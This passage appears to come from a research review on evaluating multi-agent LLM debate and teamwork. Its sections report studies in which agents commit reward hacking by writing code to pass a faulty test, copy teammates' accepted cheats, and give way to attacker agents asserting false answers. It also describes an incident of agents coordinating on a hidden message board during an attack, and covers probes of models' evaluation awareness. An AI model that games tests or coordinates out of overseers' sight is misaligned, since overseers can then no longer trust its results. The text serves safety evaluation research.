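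In the atropine example, agents recommended the drug for contradictory reasons. An evaluator could test whether agents share a reason by asking them about a patient with a transplanted heart. Atropine usually fails in such patients because it works by blocking signals from a nerve that the surgeon has cut. An agent that believes the drug stimulates the heart directly should expect it to work. However, an agent that has memorised the fact about transplants could answer correctly even if it relied on the wrong explanation when it first recommended the drug.

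### Private answers that point the other way

Asking for confidential answers can produce opposite results in different settings. In the role-play experiments by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, agents under pressure often agreed in public but maintained their own position off the record. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found false answers that agents gave privately but rarely endorsed in public.

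In one experiment, ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of them were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the other agents answered the question in a separate call that their peers could not see. Across six models, 0.6% of these agents ended with the false answer when there was no attacker, 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three. With three attackers, the agents' private answers were false after 51.6% of their turns, but they endorsed the false answer in only 19.7% of their messages.

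The two percentages are not directly comparable. Agents must answer the private question, but their chat messages can ignore the disputed claim, as 36.6% of messages did when the private answer was false. Agents with the correct private answer also often left it unsaid, rejecting the false claim in only 61.9% of turns. Much of the gap may therefore come from what agents happen to discuss. In 28.6% of turns with a false private answer, the agent addressed the claim but hedged or rejected it, which is better evidence of a mismatch.

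Some of these agents could have changed their answer after speaking, because the private question came at the end of the round. Huang and colleagues checked for this using the agents that spoke last, and the results held. The false answers also persisted when the prompt asked for the agent's own view. The two sets of experiments show that a transcript can overstate agreement in one setting and understate it in another.

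### Agreement and validity

A behavioural test of accuracy needs a standard outside the group. Using agreement between models as that standard can hide errors the models share, as in the panel of nine judges that was worth about two independent votes. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found the same problem in a task where people also disagree.

GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read 100 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring and decided why a student had gone wrong, choosing from five causes or "not applicable". Two trained people labelled the excerpts separately, then discussed the 29 they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance agreement in the same way as CAPA, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

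| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two people before discussion | 0.588 |
| Each model and the human consensus | 0.524–0.597 |
| Majority vote of the models and the human consensus | 0.568 |
| Pairs of models | 0.755–0.781 |

The three models all tended to diagnose a conceptual gap, meaning a wrong mathematical idea. When they mislabelled an excerpt from any other category, this was the label they chose most often. The human consensus was "not applicable" for 21% of excerpts, while the models chose that label for 9–10%. In one excerpt, the student's words became unintelligible before the final answer, so the people made no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

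The models matched the consensus about as well as the two people had initially matched each other, so the study does not show that a model is worse than one trained person. The sample was small and deliberately included many difficult cases. All the models received the same 17 worked examples, which may have encouraged similar errors. But the majority vote matched the consensus no better than the best single model, so combining the models did not correct their shared bias.

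Comparisons with people can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers often combine several human ratings into one label, which removes some of the individual raters' errors. Suppose each rating is an item's true quality plus an independent error with half the variance of quality. Two raters' scores then correlate at 1/1.5, or 0.67. A model as error-prone as a person correlates at 0.78 with the average of six raters, so it appears more accurate than a person.

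*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in evaluations of software. Six people and GPT-4 had rated how well commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for each change. GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.75, while agreement among the people was 0.69. When the researchers instead compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.78.

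A model can also appear to outperform human raters because the test items were chosen for those raters' disagreement, which guarantees that their agreement will be low. On code summaries where the raters disagreed most, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat them by 0.43 at judging whether a summary covered the content. When He and colleagues put a held-out human rater in the model's place, that person also appeared to lead, by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, compared with the model's 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items.

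Having agents negotiate a score did not reliably help. On a scale where 0 is random scoring and 1 is the level of agreement among people, GPT-5.4-mini alone scored 0.61 for judging whether a commit message described what had changed, while a system in which several agents based on the same model negotiated a consensus scored 0.76. For judging whether the message explained why, the single model scored 0.62 and the group scored 0.53.

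### Cheating that spreads through a group

Accuracy and error rates measured on single agents may not carry over to a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with reward hacking, the exploitation of a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong result, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

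In team conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each submission. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments with different sets of problems, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
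| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat presented as the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |

An evaluator who tested agents alone on the bare task would have badly underestimated cheating in teams. But agents also cheated without a live team. One sentence about acceptance raised the cheating rate to 44%, and most agents copied a cheat they took for their own work. A test of a single agent could therefore have revealed the tendency if it had included the kind of material a team produces. Hu and Qu similarly found that a wrong answer can influence a model even when no speaker states it.

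Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' previous code but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agent sessions involved cheating, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

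When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the system had already accepted. A safety test that checks only whether some agent objects would miss this difference.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside such experiments. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used a hidden message board while attacking the AI company Hugging Face. In its written reasoning, one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the incident does not show how much the agents influenced each other. Anderson also notes that developers' published safety reports contain very few tests of groups. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends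 testing the whole system over many rounds in conditions close to its intended use, because failures may take time to spread.

### Measuring the discussion

A transcript also contains information about how a group reached its answer. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, analysed debates about city planning, politics and exam questions. A language model scored the reasoning in each message, and the researchers combined these scores with the agents' changes of position to measure four aspects of the process:

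- Engagement is the average size of the agents' changes of position, with more weight on well-reasoned changes.
- Responsiveness measures how often agents move closer to the rest of the group, again with more weight on well-reasoned changes.
- Influence asymmetry is high when one agent accounts for most of the changes in the others.
- Balance is high when disagreement narrows gradually, and low when it collapses in one round or repeatedly grows and shrinks.

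They also measured stability (whether any agent would prefer a different final position given the others' positions) and welfare (the change in the agents' satisfaction). To check the process measures, they prompted agents to misbehave in specific ways. Engagement fell by 81% when agents refused to change position, and the asymmetry score worsened by 83% when one agent dominated.

For influence asymmetry, an agent gains influence when another adopts its previous answer. If *p* is the distribution of influence over *A* agents and *H* is its entropy, then

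asymmetry = 1 − *H*(*p*) / log *A*

In one of the researchers' examples, the correct answer is 40 and three agents start with 20, 40 and 50. The second agent switches to 20 because the first said so, and then the third does the same. This would score as a success on a measure of consensus. If the two changes get equal quality scores, the first agent has two thirds of the influence and the second has one third, because the third agent's new answer matches both of theirs. The asymmetry is then 0.42. It would be 1 if the second and third agents had switched in the same round.

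This measure can show that one agent shaped the result, but not whether its influence was justified. Asymmetry and balance would be the same if the first agent had been right and had convinced the others in turn. Only the quality scores could distinguish persuasion from copying, and they depend on another language model's judgment.

The researchers tested the measures against people's preferences between pairs of debates, where guessing would match 50% of the time, and against the correctness of answers to 100 exam questions.

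| Signal | Match with human preference | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 51–57% | 0.17–0.20 |
| Score from a language-model judge | 56–63% | 0.35–0.39 |
| Average of process measures | 70–75% | 0.52–0.57 |

The comparison with human preferences is biased towards the process measures, because the instructions asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence. Correctness is a more independent test. When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Part of this difference may come from how the measures are defined, since a group cannot recover without changing answers, and such changes raise its engagement score.

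Under the stability score, an agent's answer to a multiple-choice question counts as stable if no other option has more support among its peers. A unanimous group therefore gets a perfect score even when it is wrong. The score doesn't measure whether the group's answer would stay the same under a new ordering or with different peers. Testing that requires running the group again.

### The case for behavioural evaluation

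Behavioural tests examine a group's answers, which are what people act on. If those answers are reliable in the conditions that matter, the group can be useful even when nobody knows how its agents reached them. Sound hidden states would not make up for unreliable answers. The tests also work on the closed models that many debate studies use.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators increasingly ask for evidence of properties, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that outputs alone cannot verify. This is a strong argument against basing such claims on behavioural tests, but it does not establish that current internal readings can verify them.

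*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how a reading of a model's internal states can mislead. Researchers had tried to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested by training probes to distinguish exam questions from casual user messages. A probe trained this way on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 98.8% of exam questions, but it also classified 94.5% of ordinary user requests as tests when they were rewritten in an exam format. Training the probe on data that varied format and purpose separately cut this error rate to 7.2%. However, the conversational test examples all came from one dataset, so the new probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

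In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) support looking inside models because two models can behave identically while one reasons soundly and the other relies on a fragile shortcut. They argue that claims about internal mechanisms should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that many current claims do not meet these standards. In one case, a feature that seemed to control refusals in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. Reading internal states also does not always improve decisions. The votes that Ni and Zou read from hidden states were at first no more accurate than stated votes.

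A well-designed behavioural experiment can also test an explanation. Vaid kept a cheat's code the same and found that labelling it as accepted made agents more likely to copy it. Vaid also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect permission to cheat, on a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission. The probe read 0.49 when the cheat was labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it was unlabelled, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the change in behaviour was the clearer evidence.

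### Designs that make behavioural tests stronger

Having agents answer separately first gives a baseline for their accuracy and shared errors before they influence one another. They must get the same instructions as in the group run. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, and follow-up experiments traced this to the sentence about acceptance in their instructions. If the baseline had left out that sentence, its effect would have looked like an effect of the team.

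In a reflection control, agents reconsider their answers without seeing messages from peers. If the control starts from the same first answers as the debate, an evaluator can attribute any extra unanimous errors in the debate, like those in Batra and colleagues' experiments, to the peers' messages.

Varying the peers tests whether a result depends on one group. Evaluators can include correct and incorrect peers, use different models and change the speaking order. They should also rotate the speakers' descriptions, since *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* reports that a peer's endorsement can make models conform more to the endorsed speaker. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) finds that small biases in individual models can grow into a biased consensus once conformity is strong enough, and that mixing different agents reduces this effect. A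 test using only copies of one model may therefore overstate the bias of a mixed group. It may also miss problems that arise only when different models interact.

Evaluators should report unanimous errors both as a share of all questions and as a share of unanimous answers. Suppose groups of agents answer 100 questions. After reflection, 60 answers are unanimous and 6 of those are wrong. After debate, 95 are unanimous and 9 are wrong. Unanimous errors have risen from 6% to 9% of all questions, so more errors will pass without a visible objection. But the error rate among unanimous answers has barely changed, from 10% to 9.5%, so a unanimous answer is about as trustworthy as before. Evaluators should also report how many unanimous errors were already unanimous in the first answers, to separate mistakes the agents shared from the start from those they came to share during the discussion.
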